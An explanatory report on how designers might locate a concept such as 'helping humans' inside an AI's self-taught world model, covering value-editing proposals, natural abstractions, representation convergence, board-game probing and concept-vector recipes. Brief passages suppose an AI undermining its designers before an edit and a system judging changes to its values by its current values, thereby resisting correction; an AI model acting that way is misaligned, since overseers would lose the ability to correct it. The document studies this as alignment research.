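# Finding a chosen concept inside an AI's self-taught world model

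## What does it mean to find a concept in a world model?

A world model is the part of an AI system or brain that learns to predict what it will observe and to represent what is going on. A concept here is a recurring pattern inside the world model that represents a kind of thing, situation or act, such as dogs, traffic jams or one person helping another. Finding a concept means working out which of the model's many internal patterns represents, for example, dogs or helping.

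Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to give AI systems the motivations their designers intended, want to find concepts in world models. If designers could find the pattern that represents something good, they might be able to make the system pursue that thing without having to define it.

### Patterns that nobody has named

A model that learns by prediction doesn't need people to label its data. It takes in a stretch of video or text and predicts what comes next. The learning algorithm compares the prediction with what does come next and adjusts the model's internal connections to reduce the error. Keeping track of things in the world helps the model predict more accurately. For example, a model trained on videos of kitchens will predict the next frame better if some pattern inside it responds to kettles that are about to boil.

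The pattern carries no label, though. It is a set of numbers that recurs when kettles are around, and the programmers who wrote the learning algorithm don't know which numbers those are. A model that has taken in a lot of language will also have learned the word "kettle", but the word and its link to the object are unlabelled patterns too. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would learn the way a brain does, calls the result a "giant unlabeled world-model" in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026).

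Prediction alone also doesn't give a system goals. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which would make random moves forever if its programmers fixed its reward at zero. So an agent needs a second component. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an article in Asterisk magazine about Byrnes's ideas, describes the brain as having two parts. A learning subsystem (neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum, striatum) models the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work, while a steering subsystem teaches it. Byrnes places the steering subsystem mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which issue rewards that mark pain as bad and food as good when you are hungry.

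The learner uses those rewards to build a value function, which assigns a valence to each thought. A "thought" here is whatever the world model is currently representing, and its valence is how good or bad it seems to the system. For a child who likes sweets, the thought of eating many of them has a positive valence. When the child overeats and feels ill, the brainstem sends negative reward and the valence of that thought drops, but the child's concept of sweets hardly changes.

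Not everyone accepts this picture of the brain. Byrnes lists evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker among those who would reject his claim that the cortex learns from scratch. The dispute matters less for the engineering question, since a designer could build a machine that works this way whether or not brains do.

### The moon, and then human flourishing

In 2023 Byrnes proposed a way to use this split between knowing and valuing, which he introduced with an example. If the person you admire most told you at an impressionable moment that the moon is wonderful, and the idea stuck, you would probably look at the moon more. You might collect moon-themed cards or volunteer for a lunar mission, and you would certainly oppose a villain who planned to blow the moon up. You wouldn't have to learn these attitudes one at a time, because they all follow from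 a single change, a high valence on the concept "the moon".

Byrnes explains the spread with a simple model. Thoughts have parts, and the valence of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts:

valence of thought = w₁ × valence of part 1 + w₂ × valence of part 2 + …

where the weights depend on what the thinker is attending to. Take the thought of a moon poster on the wall, with made-up numbers. Let "the moon" have weight 0.5, "poster on a wall" 0.3 and "white circle on black" 0.2, and let their valences start at 0, 1 and 0. The poster scores 0.3. Raise the moon's valence to 10 and it scores 5.3, though nobody touched the listener's opinion of posters. The exploding moon needs an extra rule, because it contains the moon too. Byrnes suggests that such a thought has two steps, moon present and then moon absent, and that the change from one to the other flips the sign.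 He was still unsure of the details.

Byrnes grants that assigning a valence to "the moon" makes little sense. An action can be good because one can do it, and a state of the world can be good because one can bring it about, but the moon is neither. People value such concepts anyway, and Byrnes thinks this ability is built into the brain's learning algorithm and might well be built into a future AI's.

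One proposal is to set what a brain-like AGI values by editing the value it assigns to a concept it has already learned. Brain-like AGI means artificial general intelligence that learns by methods similar to those a brain uses within one lifetime. First the designers let the system learn about the world, including a lot of human language, until it has the concept "human flourishing", which it needs to understand people who use the phrase. Next they find the activations, the internal numbers, that go with that concept. One crude way is to play the system videos and record which units respond when somebody says the words. Then they edit the value function so that this pattern has an extremely high valence, perhaps with everything else set to zero. From then on the system would judge every thought and plan by how strongly it activates "human flourishing".

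The designers have to time their intervention carefully, acting after the system has learned the concept but before it is able and willing to undermine them. Setting all other valences to zero also causes trouble, because a system that assigns no value to recharging its battery may fail to do it. Byrnes suggests letting the old valences fade gradually while the learning algorithm assigns new value to whatever turns out to serve human flourishing.

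Byrnes chose "human flourishing" over something more carefully worked out because he wants a concept that the world model can match against plausible real situations. He considered "coherent extrapolated volition", a philosophical notion of what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer, but for him it mostly brought to mind blog posts and thought experiments. He could not have told whether a possible future fitted it. A reader proposed a different target, roughly the total subjective utility of all sentient beings, weighted by how conscious each is. Byrnes liked the sentiment but objected that this is a composite thought which takes several steps to assemble, and the plan needs a single atomic chunk of the world model. The additive model above suggests that this is because a composite has no pattern of its own to edit. The valence would have to be attached to its pieces,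 such as "total" or "weighted", where it would be useless.

Byrnes had no strong reason to think the plan would or wouldn't lead to a good future, by which he meant one much better than today but nowhere near the best possible. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (2023) was more optimistic and named it as one of two plans that deserved more attention. Byrnes has since become more pessimistic. At the end of 2025, in *My AGI safety research*, he wrote that plans of this type have "severe issues" that may or may not be solvable. In his view, they clash with continuous learning, with shifts in the situations the system meets and with the need to stretch concepts to new cases. They also produce a motivation system unlike that of any agent that has ever existed, and they feel to him like a hacky mess. He reached the same verdict on his main alternative, which is to give the AI a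 reward function modelled on human social instincts. None of these problems implies that the designers would fail to find the concept in the first place. They mostly concern what happens afterwards, though continuous learning bears on finding it too, since a pattern may stand for something slightly different a few days after it is found.

### Where to look

From here on, the running example is "helping humans", a more modest target than flourishing. It has many everyday instances, such as carrying a neighbour's shopping or fixing a stranger's code, so a system that learns from human material has a fair chance of acquiring it as a single concept. However, an AI's concept of others helping may not cover its own conduct, a difficulty that flourishing mostly avoids.

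The designers look for a concept such as "helping humans" in the world model, then make their edit in the value function. The value function is a poor place to look for the concept because it scores thoughts, and a high score does not reveal what the thought was about. (Byrnes's Thought Assessors, components trained to score a thought on one named quality, are a partial exception.) The part of the system that chooses actions is also a poor place to look, because actions are ambiguous. A machine may hand someone a glass of water to help them, to win their trust, or because handing over glasses is its job. The world model has to distinguish these situations to predict what follows, whether or not the system values them.

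John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had described a similar plan a year earlier in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". He assumes that the AI ends up with an internal concept for a suitable target, such as what the user intends. He also assumes that training produces a general-purpose search process inside the AI, a component that takes in a goal and looks for ways to reach it. If both assumptions hold, the designers identify the concept and the search process, then rewire the search process to aim at the concept.

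Wentworth expects the first step to be more like writing the target in the AI's own internal language than selecting an existing concept. Byrnes, by contrast, insists on an atomic concept. This disagreement matters less for finding concepts than it seems to, because composing a target from internal pieces also requires finding those pieces first.

The second assumption drew the most criticism. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one critic argued that open-ended search takes a lot of computation and that training will favour shortcuts tuned to a particular goal. Another pointed to the chess engine Stockfish, which is fast because it uses rules of thumb about winning. Those rules would be useless if its goal were to keep as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment and help with any goal in it, as straight-line distance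 helps with finding any route through a maze. The worry about whether a search process exists largely doesn't apply to brain-like AGI, because its programmers would build in the planner and the value function themselves. But the Stockfish objection still partly applies. The battery-charging habits that Byrnes's edit might erase are goal-specific shortcuts, and the system would have to relearn them.

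Retargeting the search is still the last step in Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025). He says the bottleneck for most plans is our poor understanding of abstraction, that is, of why some concepts suit the world so well.

### Reading and writing activations

The practical tools come mostly from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, and they use a little geometry. For example, when a toy network with three units processes a sentence about a nurse changing a dressing, the units might take the values 2, 2 and 4. These values are the network's activations, and we can treat them as one vector, (2, 2, 4). A real network has thousands of units or more, but the arithmetic is the same.

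A concept vector is a direction in this space that researchers take to stand for a concept. Say they have settled on (1, 0, 2) for "helping humans". To see how well the nurse sentence lines up with it they can use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, c) = (a · c) / (|a| |c|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the vectors' entry-by-entry products, 2 + 0 + 8 = 10. The lengths are √24 and √5, so the similarity is about 0.91, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no alignment. A sentence about drizzle with activations (2, 3, −1) has a similarity of exactly 0.

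Probing means training a small classifier on labelled examples to read a concept from activations. Here the probe might learn to add the first number to twice the third and label a sentence "helping" if the total exceeds 5. The nurse sentence scores 10 and the drizzle sentence scores 0. Steering means changing the activations while the model is running. For example, we could add (1, 0, 2) to the drizzle sentence's activations, giving (3, 3, 1), and check whether the model now continues with somebody lending an umbrella.

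All of this applies to any system with measurable units, including brains. Nobody can check whether a brain-like AGI would represent "helping humans" as a single direction, because no such system exists. Byrnes's 2026 revision also warns against relying too heavily on interpretability. Some of what a world model learns may be hard to describe, like the thousands of unspoken tricks of a charismatic salesperson. There may be millions of entries to study, and they will keep changing as the system runs. A company that keeps pausing its AI to inspect it may also lose to one that doesn't. Searching for one concept makes the number of entries less of a problem, since most can remain unexplained, but researchers still need to know something about an entry's neighbours to be sure what it represents.

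The main difficulty is that a pattern that is active whenever the concept is present may stand for something else that is usually present too. Suppose somebody said thank you in every one of the researchers' examples of helping. Then (1, 0, 2) may be the direction for gratitude, and the nurse would score just as well. Byrnes conceded that his own video method has a version of this problem, since the units that respond might stand for a person saying the words.

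The AI could not be relied on to correct such a mistake. Byrnes argues that a system which values the real moon would reject a plan to fool itself with a paper one, because it judges the plan by its current values. Likewise, a system with a high valence on gratitude would judge any proposal to change that valence by how much gratitude it expected the change to produce. The candidate units therefore have to be checked before the edit. In 2023, Byrnes suggested that this might involve studying when the units are and aren't active, and what they connect to.

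## Will a model trained without labels contain the concept?

A world model may not have a pattern for "helping humans", and designers who look for one may not notice that it's missing. One of the simplest ways to look is to take the average activations on examples with the concept and subtract the average on examples without it. Suppose a researcher believes that the toy network from the last section has a concept of sentences written on a Tuesday. The nurse sentence, with activations (2, 2, 4), was written on a Tuesday, and the drizzle sentence, with (2, 3, −1), on a Friday. The subtraction gives (0, −1, 5), which looks like any other concept vector even if the network has no such concept.

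Probes have the same weakness. With 20 examples and a thousand units, a linear probe can almost always sort the examples perfectly, even if the researcher labelled them at random. Testing the probe on new examples will reveal random labels, but it won't reveal that the probe has confused the concept with gratitude if the new examples contain thank-yous too. So it helps to know beforehand how likely the model is to have the concept.

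### Why prediction might produce it

The simplest reason to expect the model to contain the concept is that people often talk about helping and act on what they say. When someone on a wobbling ladder says "give me a hand", a model trained to predict the next few seconds of video should predict that the other person will hold the ladder rather than clap. It will predict such cases correctly more often if it represents what the speaker means.

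The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq extends this argument to values in the comments on Wentworth's essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). People often try to explain what they would want if they thought harder, and mostly fail. Bushnaq expects a system to predict their words and later actions much better if it represents what they were trying to say. In the same way, knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps you guess which mistakes students will make.

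That only shows that the information should be somewhere in the model. It could still be spread over many patterns. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is more specific, and in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) he splits it into three claims:

1. For most physical systems, a short summary holds all the information that matters far away from the system.
2. These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
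3. A wide variety of minds and machines learn approximately the same summaries.

One of his examples is a box of perfectly bouncing balls. Chaos soon wipes out all information about each ball's position and speed, but the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same. A physicist or a neural network predicting the box's behavior from outside needs little else.

In the mathematical version, X₁ and X₂ are two parts of the world that lie far apart, and Λ is the summary. The summary has to satisfy

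P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

which means that once you know the summary, the details of one part tell you nothing more about the other. Later versions add that either part alone must be enough to work out the summary. Daytime roughly meets both conditions. The brightness in your garden reveals that it is day, and so does the brightness outside your office, but once you know it is day, the garden has little more to tell you about the office. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell prove that if two learners make the same predictions, and each has a summary that meets both conditions, then one can compute either summary from the other.

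"Helping humans" doesn't obviously meet the theorem's conditions. If Ana carries a sofa upstairs for Ben, you can't tell from the sofa's new position whether she was doing him a favour or working for a removal firm. The theorem therefore gives less reason to expect learners to share a concept of helping than a concept of daytime. They could still share the concept of helping for some other reason. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) separates the claim that different systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical description of those abstractions, and the claim could be true even if the description is wrong.

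### Do separately trained models agree?

Wentworth's third claim, about convergence, is the easiest to test on existing networks. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable. For their main measure, they took 1,024 captioned pictures and found each picture's ten nearest neighbours, the other pictures whose activations in a vision model were most similar to its own. They did the same for the captions in a language model, then counted how many of the ten neighbours the two models had in common. Unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours (10/1023).

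Researchers still disagree about how much different models' representations converge. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some popular similarity scores are positive even for unrelated networks, and higher for wider ones. Studies also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper networks more chances to score high by luck. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. They tested 204 pairs of models. One score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all samples at once, and its correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For a score based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. On this evidence, as models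 become more capable, they increasingly match in which samples they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that the agreement went further. It linked all the samples in each model into a single tree, using the shortest links possible, and found that the trees also grew more alike as models became more capable. The trend flattened when the links also had to match in length. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculated that about 88% of the links the trees shared joined a sample to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeat the earlier result. It also argued that the shuffling method can itself erase a trend when applied to the best match among many layers. When it compared fixed layers, the trend in CKA kept its direction. Whether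 the overall arrangement converges is still open.

Neighbour overlap also falls sharply when researchers use many more samples but count the same number of neighbours. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to scale, because the ten nearest samples in a larger set are closer and the comparison therefore depends on finer distinctions. This matters for helping because the designers need the model to separate it from currying favour, and a model might easily place helping near other friendly behaviour without making that distinction.

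Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to this report's world models, in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*. They trained small networks to predict what would happen next in five simulated tasks, such as steering through a maze or moving a rope. Each predictor received its input from a different vision network, which stayed fixed. When the vision networks were transformers, the design behind today's language models, the predictors mostly came to share more neighbours during the first ten passes through the data. Similarity usually dropped at the start of training before it recovered, which suggests that the predictors hadn't just inherited it from their vision networks. A predictor that used ResNet, an older convolutional design, stayed different from the others.

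Li and colleagues also used a small trained adapter to join the first half of one predictor to the second half of another. The best combination reached its goal in 90% of maze trials, compared with 100% for both original predictors. In a harder task it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 90% and 86% for the originals, and two other combinations almost always failed. So parts of one self-taught world model can sometimes work inside another, but these were toy worlds with no people and no behavior like helping.

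Two studies of language models give reasons for caution. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that networks with random connections were more alike (CKA score 0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so some of the similarity must come from the models' shared design rather than from training. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three of the four models it tested robustly grouped concepts from the same topic, but only one robustly grouped true synonyms that looked different on the page. This is more consistent with learning which words appear together than with learning what they mean, although the study leaves the question open.

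Agreement between models also doesn't establish Wentworth's second claim, which is about agreement with people. The models in these comparisons learned largely from human pictures and writing, so they may agree because their training data was similar. That would matter less for a brain-like AGI that also learned from human material, but its design might differ from a transformer's more than a ResNet's does.

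### The case for alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, rejected the optimistic view in a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism. He wrote that whatever is going on inside GPT-3, an early large language model, is "very likely, incredibly alien". Nate Soares, his co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), also expects training to produce minds that work in ways foreign to ours. This is the alien-ontology objection. An ontology is the set of concepts a system uses to represent the world.

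In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth imagines a system in which a faithful translation of a human concept would be too long to fit. Designers could not give such a system human values or get it to follow instructions reliably, and interpretability researchers would find only weak correlations that break down in new situations. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at 10–20%.

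Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was more moderate than his list. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, since electrons are part of the world it has to predict. He expects larger differences from human concepts when the concepts concern actions and the uses of things, and the largest when they depend on the thinker's own make-up. His example is "easy to understand", because an AI may have nothing like human effort. But a system that predicts people has a use for "easy for a human to understand", even if it never applies the idea to itself.

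By this reasoning, a model should be less likely to learn the concept of "helping humans" than the concept of electrons, but it still might. Whether Ana helped Ben depends largely on what Ben wanted, which is a fact about the world outside the AI. The concept is harder to learn where people rely on their own sense of what counts as help, such as when Ben didn't ask for the help and will resent it.

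Byrnes, by contrast, thinks there would be something to find, but that it wouldn't have clear boundaries. He has described "human flourishing" as "just a fuzzy bundle of learned associations" in the AGI's world model. He also considered matching an AI's world model to one that people can read, and thought the best anyone could hope for was a fuzzy match, in which one entry corresponds to several in the other model and some correspond to nothing.

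### What two board games showed

The clearest early evidence came from games, where a program can work out exactly which concepts apply to a position. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. The model was never given the board or the rules, yet only about one in 10,000 of its predicted moves was illegal. To test whether it was keeping track of the board, the researchers trained probes to identify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, got about a fifth of the squares wrong, while more complex probes got under 2% wrong. The model seemed to represent the board, but in a complicated way.

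In 2023 Neel Nanda found that linear probes for "black" had failed because of the choice of labels. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players in turn, so its predictions depend on which discs belong to the player about to move. When Nanda relabelled the discs "mine" and "theirs" from that player's perspective, linear probes were right about 99% of the time. A unit that is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs" would be +1 for a black disc when black is about to move and −1 when white is, which averages out to zero. Recovering the colour would require multiplying this number by another that records whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. When Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg edited the activations along the new directions, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board.

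In 2024, Adam Karvonen found the same "mine and theirs" format in a model trained on written records of chess games. The same year, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reported that the Othello model computes its board with many local rules, each covering a few squares and moves. A concept can be easy to read in a model even if the process that produces it is messy. The Othello case also shows that a failed search doesn't prove that the concept is missing. The model may have a slightly different concept, such as "makes progress on what this person is trying to do" rather than "helps".

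AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself and saw no human games. Unlike Othello-GPT, which was trained only to predict moves, AlphaZero was rewarded for winning, but nobody gave it any chess concepts. Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used code to label positions with human concepts, such as whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move. They trained linear probes at each layer and at many points during training to chart when and where each concept became readable. Many became readable during a fairly short early stretch of training. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who worked on the study, compared versions of the program from that stretch. He thought it had learned the value of the pieces first, then king safety, then which attacks would succeed.

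In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a later study of AlphaZero, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people didn't have. They extracted patterns that were missing from human games and showed examples to four top grandmasters, who then did better on similar positions. A self-taught system can evidently have both human concepts and concepts that people lack. The grandmasters could learn the ones they were shown, but the researchers had selected those for being learnable, so there may be others that no grandmaster could learn.

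### Four things the designers might find

In the best case, the model contains one clean concept, such as "my disc on this square" in Othello-GPT, and designers can concentrate on identifying it correctly.

The model might instead have several narrower concepts of helping, such as rescuing, teaching, lending and fixing code, with no pattern common to all of them. Similarly, some languages have one word for a mother's brother and another for a father's brother, but none for "uncle". If the designers averaged over examples of helping, they would get a mixture weighted towards whichever kind they had collected most of. If most of the examples came from programming forums, a system that valued this mixture might fix people's code but not help someone who had fallen down the stairs.

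A third possibility is a blend, in which one pattern covers both helping and something that usually comes with it, such as being polite. This is worse than choosing the wrong vector, because the model contains no better one to switch to. If its training never required it to distinguish a rude rescuer from a polite bystander, the designers would have to train it on cases where people help rudely or are polite without helping.

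The concept may not be there. Training a model only on mazes doesn't require it to represent helping, and even a rich model can lack a particular pattern. Researchers who searched a language model for a lasting emotional state, for example, didn't find one. The designers could give the model more to learn from and search again, or try describing the concept in other terms, as Nanda did with the discs.

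## How does making the model think of a concept reveal it?

If the model has a concept of helping humans, designers can evoke it with inputs or instructions that make the model think about helping, and record the model's activations each time. They average the recordings, so that details peculiar to one input mostly cancel out. Then they subtract a baseline, which is the average on inputs without the concept, to get a candidate concept vector.

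### Why subtract a baseline?

Most of what a network represents at any moment has nothing to do with the concept. In a simplified example, a network has three units. The first is high for any English text, the second rises when a text is about people dealing with each other, and the third rises when somebody is helping. Real units rarely have such clear roles, and the designers wouldn't know what each one responds to. Stories about helping give average activations of (10, 4, 3), a line from an invoice gives (10, 0, 0), and a sentence about two people quarrelling gives (10, 4, 0).

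The table shows the vector the designers would get from each baseline, and that vector's cosine similarity with three new texts.

| Baseline | Vector | Invoice | Quarrel | Helping story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 4, 3) | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Invoices | (0, 4, 3) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Stories of people doing other things | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

Without a baseline, even the invoice scores 0.89, because the first unit outweighs the other two. Subtracting invoices fixes that, but the new vector represents people dealing with each other more than it represents helping, and a quarrel still scores two thirds as high as a helping story. Only the last baseline isolates the third unit. The baseline therefore partly determines which concept the designers find, which is why contrast sets match their examples much more closely.

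The helping story's score falls from row to row because its activations still include the large first number. The relevant measure is how clearly its score stands out from those of the other texts.

### Videos, prompts and stories

Byrnes's idea of playing videos to the system relies on passive exposure, so it needs no cooperation and would work on a system that can't yet follow instructions. But the designers control only what is on the screen. While a character offers to help, the system may be representing the character's accent or a dog in the background.

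A direct prompt, such as a question about helping, gives the designers more control over the topic and the timing. However, it puts the concept's name into the input, so the activations may represent that word, or the answer the model is about to give, more than the idea.

The designers can also have the model generate examples, such as stories in which one person helps another, and then record its activations as it reads them. The stories don't need to contain the word "help." The drawback is that they depend on the model's concept of helping, which may differ from the designers'.

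### "Tell me about dust"

Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, used a direct prompt in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He wanted concept vectors to add to a model's activations, to see whether the model would notice. He built the first few from hand-picked pairs of scenarios, but found this hard to do in a controlled way for many concepts, because different models may represent different things, at different points, in response to the same text.

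His more systematic method used the prompt "Tell me about {word}", with a new word in the slot each time. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and each of its layers produces a set of activations for every token. Lindsey recorded the activations at the colon just before the model's reply. He did the same for 100 baseline words, such as desks, gondolas and courage, and subtracted their average:

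vector for "dust" = activations after "Tell me about dust" − average activations after the same prompt with each baseline word

He made 50 vectors this way, for words ranging from denim and milk to secrecy and peace.

The colon is a convenient place to read from because the model has processed the whole request by then but hasn't started its answer. It must therefore have some record of what the answer will be about. Every prompt also ends with the same token in the same role, so the subtraction removes the effects of the colon itself, the form of the request and any general preparation to explain something.

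This method doesn't remove things that are specific to one word. Lindsey used a single prompt per word, so he didn't average over different contexts. The vector for "dust" could include the word's spelling, or a plan to open with a definition of dust. Lindsey accepts that his vectors may carry unintended meanings, and suggests trying several ways of obtaining them.

"Helping humans" would be an awkward phrase to put in the slot because every baseline prompt is already a request for help. If the model represents itself as helping whenever it gets such a request, subtracting the baseline would remove that part of the concept and leave helping as a topic.

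### Thinking of aquariums while writing something else

Lindsey also tested whether a model would represent a concept just because it had been told to. He asked it to write out an ordinary sentence, such as one about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall, while thinking about aquariums, and to write nothing else. At each token of the sentence, he measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations and its aquarium vector. For comparison, he told the model not to think about aquariums, and measured the activations' similarity to vectors for unrelated words.

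All the Claude models tested, from the Claude 3 generation to Opus 4.1, represented a word such as "aquariums" more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as telling the model to do so. The difference usually appeared in the second half of the layers and shrank towards the end. In Opus 4.1, the word's representation had fallen back to the level of unrelated words by the final layer, where it would have little effect on what the model wrote, but in the Claude 3 models some of it remained.

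This is encouraging for anyone trying to find a concept, because an instruction can evoke one that never shows up in the output. But most models also represented aquariums more strongly than unrelated words when told *not* to think about them, so merely mentioning a word affects what the model represents. Lindsey suspects that attention, the mechanism by which a transformer retrieves information from earlier tokens, always carries a little of the word forward, and that the instruction marks it as worth retrieving. Both the vector and the test relied on prompts containing the word, so they could agree because both picked up the word "aquariums" rather than the concept.

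The trace also tended to rise sharply on a few tokens of the sentence, with no obvious pattern to which ones. Someone who read the activations at one arbitrary token could easily have missed it.

### A recipe with 205,200 stories

The most thorough attempt to evoke concepts through stories is in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic. They looked for 171 emotion concepts, from "afraid" to "worthless", in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they expect similar methods to work for many other kinds of concept.

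They asked the model to write 12 short stories for every combination of emotion and topic. With 100 topics, this made 205,200 stories. The topics were everyday events, such as a neighbour wanting to put up a fence or a tenant getting an eviction notice. The model had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances, without using the emotion word or any direct synonym. In one story for "calm", a cook learns that the head chef has retired and keeps chopping vegetables with steady strokes.

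The researchers then turned the stories into vectors, and each step removed something different:

1. They averaged the activations within each story, starting at the 50th token. This leaves out the opening, where the emotion may not be apparent yet, and smooths over individual words.
2. They averaged over all 1,200 stories for each emotion. Because every emotion had the same 100 topics, fences and evictions contribute about equally to every average.
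3. They subtracted the mean over all 171 emotions. This takes away what the stories share, such as being short fiction in the same model's style. It also takes away whatever the emotions have in common, so the vector for "afraid" represents fear as opposed to other emotions.
4. They removed the main components of neutral text. The model wrote dialogues with no emotional content, and the researchers found the directions along which the activations on those dialogues varied most, keeping enough of them to account for half the variance. They then removed these directions from every emotion vector.

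If u is a vector after the third step and p₁, p₂ and so on are the neutral directions, each of length 1, the fourth step computes

v = u − (u · p₁) p₁ − (u · p₂) p₂ − …

Suppose the third step produced (0, 1, 3) for the toy network, and neutral text varies mostly along (0, 1, 0), perhaps because some of it is more formal. The dot product is 1, so the clean-up subtracts (0, 1, 0) and leaves (0, 0, 3). The clean-up would remove the second unit's contribution even if that were part of how the model represents fear.

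To find the concept of helping, the designers would need different neutral text, because the dialogues in the emotion study all show an AI helping somebody with a question or task. The dialogues vary in the kind of help given, so removing their main directions might remove distinctions that are part of the concept.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the last step reduced token-to-token fluctuations but didn't change their overall results. Within the stories, the vectors generally responded most to passages where a character's emotion showed or could be inferred. This is reassuring because a vector for a general feature of style should respond throughout. Still, Sofroniew and colleagues think the vectors probably retain some quirks of the stories.

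### Does the recipe work on other models?

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main direction along which the 171 vectors differed correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The second direction correlated at 0.66 with ratings of how intense it is. Several researchers have repeated the procedure on models whose weights anyone can download, and most of them also compared the layout of the vectors with how people rate emotions.

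Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed the original method most closely. He used a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B trained only to predict text. He had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories, then read Gemma's activations about two thirds of the way through the model, as the original study did with Claude. The correlation was 0.72 for pleasantness. For intensity it was 0.67, but only with all 171 emotions and in late layers, so Hollowell did not count that result as replicated.

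This is good evidence that the recipe finds something stable, but weaker evidence that it finds concepts. Hollowell saw much of the same layout in Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed numbers the network starts with for each token before using any context, where the correlation for pleasantness was already 0.48. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected this and treated the layout as a sanity check. A vector for "afraid" can sit near "anxious" and far from "joyful" without representing anyone's fear in a particular situation.

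Hollowell also looked at where the vectors were most active in ordinary documents. At least 52% of them peaked on tokens that carry no concept of their own. Even when a document contained the emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. The vectors may still be right, because transformers can collect the meaning of a passage at a punctuation mark or a name. But researchers who judge a vector by the single token that activates it most will often be looking at an uninformative token.

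Unfamiliar situations are a better test of whether a vector represents the concept. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, used the full number of stories on Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, and tried 12 short messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one about a dog that has died. The intended emotion scored highest of the 12 candidates in nine cases. The scores need some caution because Hong calls them cosine similarities but reports values up to 2 in another test. A cosine can't exceed 1, so they must be some other measure of alignment. Adding the vectors to Llama's activations shifted its preferences in the opposite direction from Claude's.

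van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, asked whether it matters who writes the stories. They used two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, had each one write nine stories per emotion, and recorded both models' activations on both sets. For pleasantness, all four combinations reached correlations between 0.72 and 0.83 at their best layer. (Choosing the best of 30 or 40 layers flatters the result somewhat.) For intensity, neither model got above 0.21 with the Apertus stories, but both got above 0.4 with the Gemma stories. So Apertus had usable information about intensity that its own stories failed to bring out.

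The best layer to read also varied. In Gemma-4-E4B, the match with pleasantness peaked well before the middle of the network and, on the Apertus stories, had almost vanished two layers later. A researcher who copied Anthropic's choice of reading two thirds of the way through the network would have found little of it. Hollowell cites work showing that such choices alone can reduce agreement between studies to almost nothing. Meanwhile, people already use the recipe as a ready-made tool. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal testimony, built vectors for 23 emotions in Llama from 125 stories each, all written by a Claude model.

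### When the model writes its own examples

A model can write 205,200 stories, which no team would do by hand. It can also cover every topic evenly for every concept, which lets the averages cancel the topics out.

The stories also show what the model's idea of the concept is. If the designers ask for stories about helping and get mostly stories about people giving advice, they know, before looking at any activations, that the model's idea of helping leans towards advice. They can then ask for more stories about carrying shopping or fixing roofs. Videos chosen by the designers would reflect only the designers' own idea of helping.

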